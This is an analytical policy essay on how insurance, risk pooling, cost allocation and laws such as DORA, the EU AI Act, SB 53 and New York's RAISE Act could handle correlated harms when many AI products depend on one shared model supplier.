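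*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reported that by November the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally thought insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding it. Kenneally's company aims to help underwriters price AI risk, so it would benefit from demand for AI cover, but the filings support that view. Trout and colleagues believe that most risk from AI agents currently falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, so an exclusion can remove protection that a customer assumed it had.

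Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer explicit AI cover, but advise them to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from the failure of an upstream model provider. This advice is reasonable for an insurer, but it removes protection against the shared failures for which the regulator needs it. Suppose A, B and C each buy full cover (60, 30 and 10 units) with this exclusion. Their insurers pay every claim when one developer fails alone, but nothing when the shared model fails. The expected shortfall of unpaid harm is 33.3, the same as when the developers removed their own faults and left the shared one. A regulator that looked only at policy limits would see 100 units of cover and wrongly conclude that no harm could go unpaid.

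The regulator should therefore count only cover that pays when the shared model fails, and check whether one insurer insures several developers, since that insurer can become another shared point of failure. Suppose one insurer sells the earlier covers of 54, 24 and 4 with no exclusion, but can pay only 60 units in a single event. It can pay any one developer's claim, but a shared fault leaves 40 units of harm unpaid instead of 18. The expected shortfall rises from 10 to 17.3.

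The cover on sale is also small compared with the losses a large AI accident could cause. Leung and colleagues list specialist AI liability policies with limits of $25 million and $50 million. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might have up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although the figure was disputed. Some developers have considered *self-insurance*, which according to EconoFact would mean setting aside investors' money for claims. This is ring-fenced cover only if the developer can't spend the money on something else first.

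### Pools, catastrophe bonds and government backing

Several proposals would raise more money than ordinary insurance policies can. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. All three authors work for a company that insures AI, so they have a commercial interest in this market, but members would have a real incentive to monitor each other because each would pay for the others' carelessness.

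Such a mutual would differ from a pool of A, B and C because frontier companies mostly train their own models. A fault in one company's model need not disable the others, which could keep earning money and pay their share, as nuclear plants can after an accident elsewhere. But there are few frontier companies, and some share cloud suppliers, so the mutual would probably still need outside money for the largest losses.

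*Catastrophe bonds* are one possible source. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. Supporters note that these bonds already cover extreme climate risks, though AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes the insurability of frontier AI as hotly debated and the lack of historical data as the main obstacle. The contract also needs a trigger everyone can observe. Leung and colleagues point out that an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match customers' losses. In the earlier example, the 1% chance of a shared fault combined a 0.6% chance of an outage with a 0.4% chance of a silent error. A bond that paid only for outages would pay nothing in two out of every five shared faults.

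A government could also cover losses above a set amount. Trout and colleagues list such backing among the arrangements that the largest risks from frontier AI may need, and Leung and colleagues cite the American scheme for terrorism insurance as a precedent. Government backing is the most dependable way to pay for losses from a very large shared fault, since a government can borrow when private firms are all in financial trouble. But Leung and colleagues consider it the arrangement most likely to encourage carelessness, and say it would need deductibles and other rules so that private parties still bear part of the loss.

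| Arrangement | How it fits the earlier methods | Main weakness in a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Separate insurance policies | Ring-fenced cover | Exclusions, or one insurer facing every claim |
| Mutual insurer | Pooled fund | Members may all be short of money at once |
| Catastrophe bond | Outside money, committed in advance | The trigger may not match the harm |
| Government backstop | Outside guarantee above the private layers | Developers may take less care |

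Some model suppliers already promise to cover certain customer claims, and some customers already use several suppliers, so Leung and colleagues expect these two arrangements to come first. They expect member-owned insurers next, then reinsurance pools (in which insurers share large losses), catastrophe bonds and finally government backing. They order the arrangements by how easy they judge each would be to set up, and the ones that could pay for the largest losses come last.

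Waiting for a disaster before creating a backstop would be risky. Trout and colleagues recall that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. If AI insurers withdrew after a shared fault, developers might be unable to renew compulsory cover, and the regulator would have to choose between suspending the requirement and stopping their products. Cover that lasts several years, or a guarantee agreed in advance, would avoid that choice.

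### Losses larger than a developer's assets

Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. They estimate that it could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would have paid for 0.3% of the direct damage. The entire American nuclear scheme provides a little over $16 billion. According to Semafor, OpenAI had raised about $60 billion and Anthropic about $32 billion by October 2025, but much of that money would not have been available for claims.

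In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also discloses that it has promised to cover others' losses without an upper limit, and that insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Legal liability gives a developer too little incentive to prevent harm when the harm exceeds what it can pay. If A has 25 units of assets and no insurance, it loses 25 units whether its failure causes 25 units of harm or 6,000. A safeguard that cuts the harm from 60 to 30 would help the public, but A would pay for it without reducing its own loss.

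This limits what wider liability can achieve by itself. Eastland (2026) describes the Trump administration's support for using liability to enforce AI safety, and expects disputes over who will pay, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, but this would help them little if the developer had no money left.

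Compulsory cover would provide money for victims. It would also give an insurer a reason to insist on safeguards, because the insurer would lose more as the harm grew, at least up to the policy limit. Where no insurer will sell enough cover, a requirement could encourage developers to form a mutual. But if the law requires more cover than anyone will provide, it becomes a ban on the product. A regulator might accept a ban for the most dangerous systems, but should choose it deliberately.

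When a developer can't buy enough cover, safeguards have to make up the difference. With ring-fenced cover, A needs at least 45 units even if B and C cover all of their own harm. If insurers will sell A only 40, no list of covers is acceptable. Suppose the regulator also requires A to limit access to its product, so that a failure causes 45 units of harm instead of 60. Covers of 40 for A, 24 for B and 4 for C then leave 17 units unpaid when the shared model fails, and 6 when B or C fails alone. The expected shortfall is about 9.7, so the system passes.

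## Dividing duties between the shared supplier and its users

So far, the regulator has placed every obligation on A, B and C. But much of the work of preventing shared faults may be possible only for the company that supplies their model. The formulas divide obligations among a fixed list of members, so a supplier that isn't on the list has a share of zero, however much it could do to prevent those faults. Ararat and Feinstein, for example, begin with *N* institutions, which then compete to lower their own requirements.

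### Adding the supplier to the example

A fault in the shared model causes 100 units of harm. One way to measure a company's contribution is by the harm its absence would have avoided. Without the supplier, the shared fault would not have existed, so its contribution is all 100 units. The absence of developer A would have avoided 60 units, that of B 30 and that of C 10. These contributions add up to 200, because each unit of harm counts once against the supplier and once against a developer.

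Shapley allocation removes the double counting by averaging the harm each member adds across every order in which the members could join. A's 60 units of harm require both A and the supplier. Whichever of the two joins second adds all 60, and each joins second in half of the orders, so each gets 30. The harm from B and C splits the same way.

| Harm from one shared fault | Supplier | A | B | C | Total |
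|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With-and-without contributions | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Shapley shares, supplier left off the list | – | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Shapley shares, supplier on the list | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

The supplier's share is smaller when the calculation also includes the developers' separate failures. Of the system's total expected shortfall of 63.3, the shares are 15.8 for the supplier, 29.2 for A, 14.2 for B and 4.2 for C.

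These figures assume that without the supplier, the products would still exist and fail only through their own faults. If the products could not exist without this model, the supplier is necessary for every failure and its share rises to 32.5. If the developers would all have used another model with the same chance of a fault, this supplier adds no risk and its share is zero. The regulator has to choose which comparison to use, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

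A regulator can also make the list too long. The model could not have run without a cloud provider's servers, so the cloud provider counts as a third necessary party. Each unit of harm then splits three ways, with 33.3 each going to the model supplier and the cloud provider, 20 to A, 10 to B and 3.3 to C. If the regulator adds a chip maker and an electricity company, the three developers' combined share falls to 20. Being necessary is therefore too weak a test for membership, and it makes more sense to include only companies that could have changed the chance of the fault or the amount of harm.

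### Charging whoever can prevent the fault

A common alternative in law and economics is to charge the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If the supplier can repair the model for less than its customers would spend protecting themselves, the supplier pays for all 100 units.

The two rules create different incentives. Suppose the supplier could cut the chance of a shared fault from 1% to 0.7% a year with extra testing, and A could cut its harm in a shared fault from 60 units to 30 by keeping a backup. Each precaution costs 0.16 units a year. The expected harm from shared faults is 1 unit a year with neither precaution, 0.7 with either one and 0.49 with both, so both are worth their cost. The table shows what each company would save in expected charges by acting alone.

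| Who pays for a shared fault | Supplier's saving from testing | A's saving from a backup | Precautions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays for its own harm | 0 | 0.30 | Backup only |
| Supplier pays for everything | 0.30 | 0 | Testing only |
| Shapley shares | 0.15 | 0.15 | Neither |
| Each pays its with-and-without contribution | 0.30 | 0.30 | Both |

Shapley allocation gives the worst result here because each company bears the whole cost of its precaution but gets only half the benefit. If the precautions cost 0.05 units each, Shapley shares would give both companies enough incentive to take them.

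The with-and-without contributions give the right incentives because each company pays for all the harm it could have avoided. Either precaution still saves 0.21 units when the other is already in place. But together the companies pay 200 units for 100 units of harm, which could drive useful products off the market. The rule also rewards mergers. If the supplier bought A, the merged company would owe 100 units after a shared fault, instead of the 160 the two would owe separately. Under Shapley allocation, they would owe a total of 80 either way.

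Companies can also solve part of the problem by contract. If developers pay for the harm they cause, the supplier's testing would save A 0.18 units a year, so A could profitably pay for it alone. But if the supplier had hundreds of small customers, each would prefer to let the others pay.

The cheapest-avoider rule requires the regulator to know who could have prevented what. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that nobody in an AI supply chain has the complete picture. The company that trains a model knows its limitations but not how customers will use it, while the users know their own purposes but may not know about failures found further up the chain. Some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but allocate duties to others according to their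 contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. (Microsoft, itself a supplier, funded the research.)

That seems more practical than searching for one cheapest avoider. In the example, the regulator could require the supplier to test and A to keep a backup. Charges are more useful for precautions that a regulator can't observe or hasn't thought of.

### When precautions depend on what others do

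If failures can spread, the value of one developer's precautions also depends on the precautions other developers take. In 2003, Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described this problem as a game of *interdependent security*.

Suppose two developers have products that call each other. Each has a 20% chance per year of an attack that costs it 100 units. If the attack succeeds, it spreads and costs the other developer 100 units as well, though neither can lose its 100 units twice. Protection costs 18 units a year and stops attacks that begin at the protected developer, but not those that arrive through the other one.

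When neither developer has protection, each has an expected loss of 20 units from direct attacks. In the 80% of years without a direct attack, each has a 20% chance of losing 100 units through the other developer, which adds 16 units to its expected loss.

In the more extreme *weakest-link* case, there is at most one attack a year, with a 20% chance, and it harms both developers if either is unprotected. This could happen if breaking into any one customer let an attacker reach the shared supplier.

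| Expected yearly cost to one developer | Interdependent security | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Both have protection | 18 | 18 |
| Only this developer has protection | 38 | 38 |
| Only the other developer has protection | 20 | 20 |
| Neither has protection | 36 | 20 |

In both games, protection costs 18 units. It reduces a developer's expected losses by 20 units if the other developer also buys it, but otherwise by only 16 in the first game and by nothing in the second. A developer should therefore buy protection only if the other does. Both can be stuck without it, although each would be better off if both bought it.

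The first game exaggerates the effect for rare failures. With a 2% chance of attack, one unprotected neighbour reduces the value of protection by only 2%. Fifty unprotected neighbours, each able to pass on its own attack, reduce it by about 64%. The problem therefore matters more in a large market where many products call one another.

Both developers would be better off if both were required to buy protection. The shared supplier could impose this requirement without a regulator by refusing access to customers that lack protection. This is another reason to list the supplier as a member, even if it can't repair every fault itself.

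### Underinvestment when failures spread

Nagaraj and Lee reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, each firm chooses what fraction of the compromises starting at its own systems to prevent, and the cost rises with the square of that fraction. Compromises that do start can spread along every path in the network, multiplied by a factor *t* at each link. Firms ignore the losses they cause to others, so they prevent too little:

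**what a firm chooses = r × (weight of paths from the firm back to itself)**

**what is best for the group = r × (weight of paths from the firm to anyone)**

Here *r* is the benefit of preventing a firm's own compromises relative to the cost. A path with *k* links has weight *t<sup>k</sup>*, and both sums include a weight of 1 for the firm itself.

Suppose a compromise at the supplier reaches A, B and C at half strength, no links lead back, and *r* is 0.3. The supplier chooses to prevent 30% of its compromises, but the best level for the group is 0.3 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 75%. A, B and C also choose 30%, which is right for them because their compromises don't spread. The gap between the chosen level and the best level for the group is largest for the company with the most dependants, so Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to base required prevention on a firm's reach through the network, not its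 stand-alone risk. In their simulation of 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each, requiring the best level for the group reduced expected harm by 39.1%.

In this model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what others do, so Nagaraj and Lee conclude that persuading firms to act together, which could work in Kunreuther and Heal's game, would achieve nothing. They say only cutting the links or requiring a minimum level of prevention would close the gap.

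But this conclusion depends on the model's assumption that compromises from different sources add up, so that a firm that has already suffered one loses just as much from the next. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a firm can lose everything only once, which is why protection is worth less to it when its neighbours have none. The model here also assumes that every firm has the same costs and losses, and that spreading is weak enough for the sum over all paths to stay finite. Even under these assumptions, there is a third remedy, which is to charge each firm an amount equal to the harm its compromises cause to others, leading it to choose the right level of prevention.

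### How charges change the choice of supplier

Nagaraj and Lee also give a reason to raise charges as more developers depend on one supplier. An attacker's gain from hitting a shared supplier grows with the number of AI agents that rely on it, unlike the gain from hitting a single target. With their illustrative numbers, an attacker who mainly wants to cause disruption prefers the shared supplier once about 5 agents depend on it, and one who wants money and fears retaliation prefers it once about 36 do. A charge that ignores how many agents depend on a supplier would therefore be too low for a popular one.

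Such a charge should encourage some developers to move, but large and small developers will respond differently. In the earlier example, leaving the shared model reduced A's Shapley share by 5.6 units and C's by 2.2. If holding cover costs 10% a year, leaving saves A 0.56 units a year and C 0.22. If building and maintaining a separate model adds 0.4 units to a developer's annual costs, A would build one and C would stay. The largest possible shared fault would then fall from 100 units to 40, which is an improvement if A's new model is about as reliable as the old one. A might also start selling access to its model, which would make it a shared supplier too.

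Using a second supplier is usually cheaper than building a model, but a regulator should be careful about giving credit for it. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a fallback doesn't count as a control if it exists only on paper. In one of the paper's examples, a company uses an AI assistant for customer service and relies on a staffed call centre as backup. If the company cuts the call centre because the assistant works well, the backup disappears without anyone having decided to remove it. Credit for a second supplier should therefore require regular, realistic testing.

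Rules can also push all developers towards one supplier. Suppose ten developers of C's size split evenly between two suppliers, each with a 1% chance of a fault, and the faults never coincide. The regulator then approves one supplier, whose chance of a fault falls to 0.8%, and lowers charges for its customers. All ten developers switch to it.

| | Two suppliers | One approved supplier |
|---|---|---|
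| Yearly chance of a fault | 2% | 0.8% |
| Harm from a fault | 50 | 100 |
| Expected harm per year | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 50 | 80 |

Approval has made the average year safer but the worst cases considerably worse. The regulator could avoid this by holding every supplier above a certain size to the same standard, without reducing their customers' own safety obligations.

Fixed costs are a separate problem for small developers. If each developer must commission its own assessment of the shared model for 0.2 units a year, the cost equals a sixth of A's expected harm but all of C's. If the supplier pays for one assessment and shares the results, the total cost falls from 0.6 units to 0.2, though developers would still need to test their own uses.

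Charging the supplier doesn't necessarily spare small developers, because the supplier will probably pass the cost on through its prices. If A, B and C use the model equally and the supplier charges by use, each pays a third of the cost, even though C causes only a tenth of the harm. C is then subsidising A, and A has little reason to make its product safer. The supplier could charge riskier customers more, but it would need to know what they do with the model.

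Another option is to exempt small developers. Exempting C from ring-fenced cover added only 1.3 units to the lowest total. But if ten developers of C's size used the same exemption, a shared fault could leave 100 units of harm uncovered. An exemption should therefore account for how many exempt developers depend on the same supplier.

### Model suppliers and compute suppliers

A model supplier can retrain a model or add filters to it, and can correct or introduce an error for every customer at once. Shelby's main concern is *silent degradation*, a gradual form of the silent errors discussed earlier. For example, a lender's model might score every application within seconds while misjudging a new group of customers. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed. That is difficult when a firm reaches the model only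 through the supplier's interface and the supplier can change the model without notice. Suitable duties for a model supplier thus include giving notice of changes, keeping old versions available, releasing updates in stages and telling customers about known errors.

A compute supplier usually can't correct a model's answers. It mainly controls the availability and security of its servers, and whether a customer's work can continue. In the earlier example, the 1% chance of a shared fault consisted of 0.6% for outages and 0.4% for silent errors. If the developers removed their own faults and the compute supplier prevented every outage, the expected shortfall would still be 100 × 0.4% / 3% = 13.3, above the tolerance of 10. To meet the tolerance, the model supplier would also have to prevent at least a quarter of the silent errors.

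The compute supplier's power to halt work is valuable if a model is causing harm and the model's supplier can't or won't stop it. But halting the model also interrupts every customer that relies on it. If an interruption does 20 units of harm and an unchecked error does 100, halting makes sense only when the chance that the error is real exceeds 20%. The compute supplier may judge that chance poorly, since it may not see what the model is used for. The regulator should decide beforehand who can order a halt and what evidence they need.

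Some companies play both roles, because large cloud providers also sell access to models. For these companies, a regulator should assign duties to each service separately, since making a company's servers more reliable does little to improve its model's answers.

### How finance regulates shared technology suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some shared suppliers directly. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities designate technology providers as critical to finance. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began with registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. These registers are a compulsory version of the inventory that an AI regulator would need.

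The authorities published their first list of 19 companies on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The list has no stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* notes that the total was still 19 when the UK made its first designations in July 2026.

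For each provider, one of the three authorities acts as lead overseer and can examine the provider's governance, risk management and resilience. Supervision may still be difficult when a provider's main operations are outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that regulators could have limited control over cloud providers even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

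The UK has a similar regime for *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them jointly. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms and showed why this might be necessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

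| Designation | Companies |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| 17 November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). By early December, the Treasury had designated large cloud providers but not the AI companies, possibly because finance did not yet depend heavily enough on them. Shelby cites a 2024 survey in which about three quarters of UK financial firms used AI, but foundation models made up only about a sixth of those uses. Those figures are two years old, and the Treasury can add companies at any time.

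Designating a cloud provider doesn't automatically bring its AI models under supervision. The UK regime covers only a company's specific services that matter to the whole financial system, as Wraight (2026) explains in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. A model that a bank uses through Google Cloud might therefore fall outside the regime. Looking at one use at a time can also understate how much a bank depends on a model supplier. Shelby describes a single supplier whose model runs a bank's customer assistant, several internal tools and the document checks for new customers. The bank might tolerate losing any one of these, but a fault in the model could disrupt all of them at once.

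Under both regimes, supervisors set resilience duties for the supplier, while financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers. Neither regime works out how much protection the system needs and then divides it. The arrangement resembles the with-and-without contributions more than the Shapley shares, because the supplier's duty doesn't reduce its customers' duties. That should preserve both sides' reasons to take precautions without making anyone pay twice for the same harm.

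These regimes protect only finance, which is their main limitation for AI. Suppose A serves banks, B serves hospitals and C serves schools. A financial supervisor would have reason to count A's 60 units of harm from a shared fault, but not the other 40. Separate supervisors for health and education could likewise count only the harm in their own sectors, and all three might underestimate the supplier's importance.

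## Fitting system-wide requirements into AI law

Laws on AI models cut across sectors, so in principle they could count all 100 units of harm from a fault in the shared model, but few such laws exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found in February that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. The European Union, California and New York have gone furthest, and all three base a company's obligations mainly on its own models or revenue.

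### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models by capability, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* singles out models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, and one of the criteria is reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

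Reach is the closest any of these laws comes to a system-wide measure, because it lets a supplier's duties depend on how many other companies use its model. But it depends only on the number of business users, not on how much harm each could cause, so three florists count as much as A, B and C. Once a supplier is designated, its list of duties also stays the same however many more customers it gains. A's own duties don't change when B and C adopt the same model.

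The supplier of a designated model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but these four duties remain in the current text, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. The words "at Union level" allow a system-wide reading, under which the Commission could ask the supplier to assess what would happen if every product built on its model failed on the same day.

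The definition of systemic risk makes that reading harder. It mentions risks that spread through the value chain, but requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in those models than in lesser ones. False answers fit this test poorly because better models tend to give fewer of them. A popular model that is not among the most advanced could therefore give the same wrong answer through thousands of products without creating a systemic risk in the legal sense. Hacker and colleagues want the EU to drop the link to the most advanced models, and a regulator concerned with shared faults would need that change.

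The code of practice, which suppliers can follow to show that they comply, is somewhat broader. The code's safety chapter requires suppliers always to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also look for other risks, and consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Hacker and colleagues note that the code recognises risks that grow with a model's reach or compound one another. But the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to suppliers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on those models, such as the products of A, B and C.

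The compute threshold may soon change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and the European Commission says it is reviewing the figure. A higher threshold would make sense for a rule about frontier capabilities, but it could exempt older models that many products still use. To keep those models covered, the Commission would have to designate them individually, based mostly on their reach. Yet it planned to put off work on the systemic-risk criteria in 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

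### When one company modifies another's model

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that retrains someone else's model takes on a model supplier's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the shared model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, A could use up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations to change it without counting as a supplier. Above that level, A would have to document only its own changes. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many companies that adapt models, and it expects few of them to reach it.

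The original supplier therefore stays responsible for the model, while A is responsible for its product under whatever rules apply to the product's use. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the supplier to tell A enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to trade secret protections. The supplier informs each customer separately, and nobody has to tell A that B and C depend on the same model.

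### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its fullest duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
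|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or designation | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours |
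| Harm the law addresses | Risks specific to the most advanced models that can spread through the value chain | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident with a listed cause | As in California |
| Company that modifies another's model | Becomes a supplier above one third of the original compute | Apparently covered only if its own training passes the threshold | As in California |
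| Can B's use of a supplier change A's duty? | No | No | No |

The American definition of catastrophic risk is useful for shared faults because it combines all the harm from a single incident, so a regulator could count the victims of A, B and C together. But the incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If the shared model gave dangerous medical advice through three products, the incident would probably fall outside the definition however many people it hurt.

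Both state laws also let each developer write its own safety framework. A regulator can penalise a developer for breaking its published promises, but the regulator has no system-wide total to compare those promises with.

### The main proposals of 2026

The most prominent American plan of 2026 was *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The waiting period responds to a collective problem, since no company wants to slow down alone. But the other duties apply company by company, and the plan doesn't size them by how many products depend on each model.

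According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the accusation that established companies are shaping the rules to keep out rivals. Whatever Anthropic's motives, market concentration matters for shared faults because, if compliance costs left fewer suppliers, more developers would depend on each one. In the earlier example, moving ten developers from two suppliers to one safer supplier raised the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases from 50 units to 80. Amodei's tests might make the remaining suppliers safer, but a regulator would have to compare that gain with the added risk from concentration, and the plan doesn't require that comparison.

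In November, three civil society groups and several researchers asked EU leaders to enforce the existing rules in full. In a letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what suppliers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed. A system-wide calculation would also need such checks, because one supplier's false declaration would distort the figures for all its customers. However, none of these proposals would base each developer's duty on a measure of the developers' combined harm.

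### What a system-wide rule would need

A *register of dependencies* comes first, and the EU already has a partial framework for one. The AI Act sets up a database of high-risk AI systems, and companies must also register some systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. For those exempt systems, the registration covers the company, the product's name and purpose, its status and the countries where it is available, but not the underlying model. Adding the model, its version and its host would produce a rough map of shared channels, though many chatbots and office tools would still be missing from the database.

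The regulator also has to write *common stress scenarios*. If A tests an outage of the shared model and B tests a bad update, the regulator can't add their results. A short list would be enough: the model is unavailable for a week, it gives wrong answers for a day before anyone notices, or its supplier withdraws it at short notice. Every developer would estimate its harm in each scenario, and the regulator would add the estimates.

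*Joint incident data* would improve estimates of the proportion of incidents that come from shared components. Four incidents at one developer, two of them from a shared component, gave a 95% interval of 7% to 93% for that proportion. If ten developers had similar records, the regulator would have 40 incidents and an interval of about 34% to 66%. This assumes the incidents are independent, but a single fault in a shared model could account for ten of them. The regulator therefore needs a common reference number for each fault, so that it can count faults as well as incidents.

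Under current law, regulators collect some of this information, but only from the companies that train the largest models. California's emergency office must publish combined, anonymous figures on critical safety incidents each year from 2027. Uuk reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Asking the companies that build on their models the same questions would show how far each fault spread.

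The legislature, or a body answerable to it, has to state the *system tolerance*, which is 10 units in the running example. The EU code can't provide that figure, because it leaves each supplier to set its own tolerance.

The remaining elements are procedural. The regulator should publish its *allocation rule* before anyone knows their share, so that developers can't lobby for the rule that favours them. It should also set a fixed *recalculation date*, perhaps once a year, with an exception for a major move from one supplier to another. Developers need a *right of appeal* against both the facts in the register and the calculation. The AI Act offers a limited model, since a supplier can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

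The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to start (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size could probably maintain a register and run a few scenarios, but it couldn't build a separate risk model for every product.

### Legal obstacles

Under a system-wide rule, A's duty can rise because of something B did. Suppose A and C share a model and B uses a different one. A's unscaled Shapley share is 35 units. If B switches to the shared model, A's share rises to 38.9, although A has changed nothing. A might argue that its legal duty should therefore stay the same.

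EU law requires regulators to treat comparable situations alike unless they have an objective reason not to. The regulator can argue that A's situation did change, because A's failures now coincide with B's. Bank regulation offers a precedent. Banks in the EU's banking union have paid into the Single Resolution Fund, which had a target of at least 1% of insured deposits. The authority in charge divided the yearly amount according to each bank's size and risk relative to the others, so each bank's contribution depended on the rest. The law therefore used aggregate-then-allocate, although it based the total on a fixed percentage of deposits rather than a measure of risk. US courts usually uphold economic rules that have a rational basis, but a regulator would still need clear authority from the legislature.

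A German bank, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, challenged its 2017 bill from the same fund, partly because it couldn't check a calculation that used other banks' secret data. In *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that this made the method unlawful, but it annulled the bill because the authority hadn't explained it adequately. The authority could keep individual banks' data secret, but it had to reveal more in anonymous form, such as the boundaries of the groups it sorted banks into. An AI regulator should plan for the same test. But with only three developers, anonymous totals wouldn't protect their data, since A could subtract its own figure and guess the rest.

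Secrecy also hides risks from the developers themselves. Reed and colleagues say commercial confidentiality is one reason for the gaps in what companies know about their supply chain. The AI Act requires authorities to treat information from model suppliers as confidential. That protects the suppliers, but a system-wide rule would need an exception for urgent warnings, so that the regulator could tell B about a fault that A had reported.

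Competition law limits what developers can arrange among themselves. If A, B and C exchanged detailed plans about suppliers and costs, or agreed which of them should leave the shared model, they could be breaking the law. It's safer for each to report to the regulator, which then publishes only combined results. Because each developer can respond alone to a charge for shared dependence, the charge can achieve some of the coordination that competitors may not lawfully arrange by agreement. A compulsory pool would need a clear legal basis, especially if its members could refuse to admit new rivals.

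Suppliers in other countries are harder to reach. The AI Act requires a model supplier based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, whom the authorities can ask for documents. But the supplier can exclude the EU from its terms. If a developer then builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the developer becomes the model's legal provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The authorities can then hold the developer responsible, but it may be unable to inspect or repair the model.

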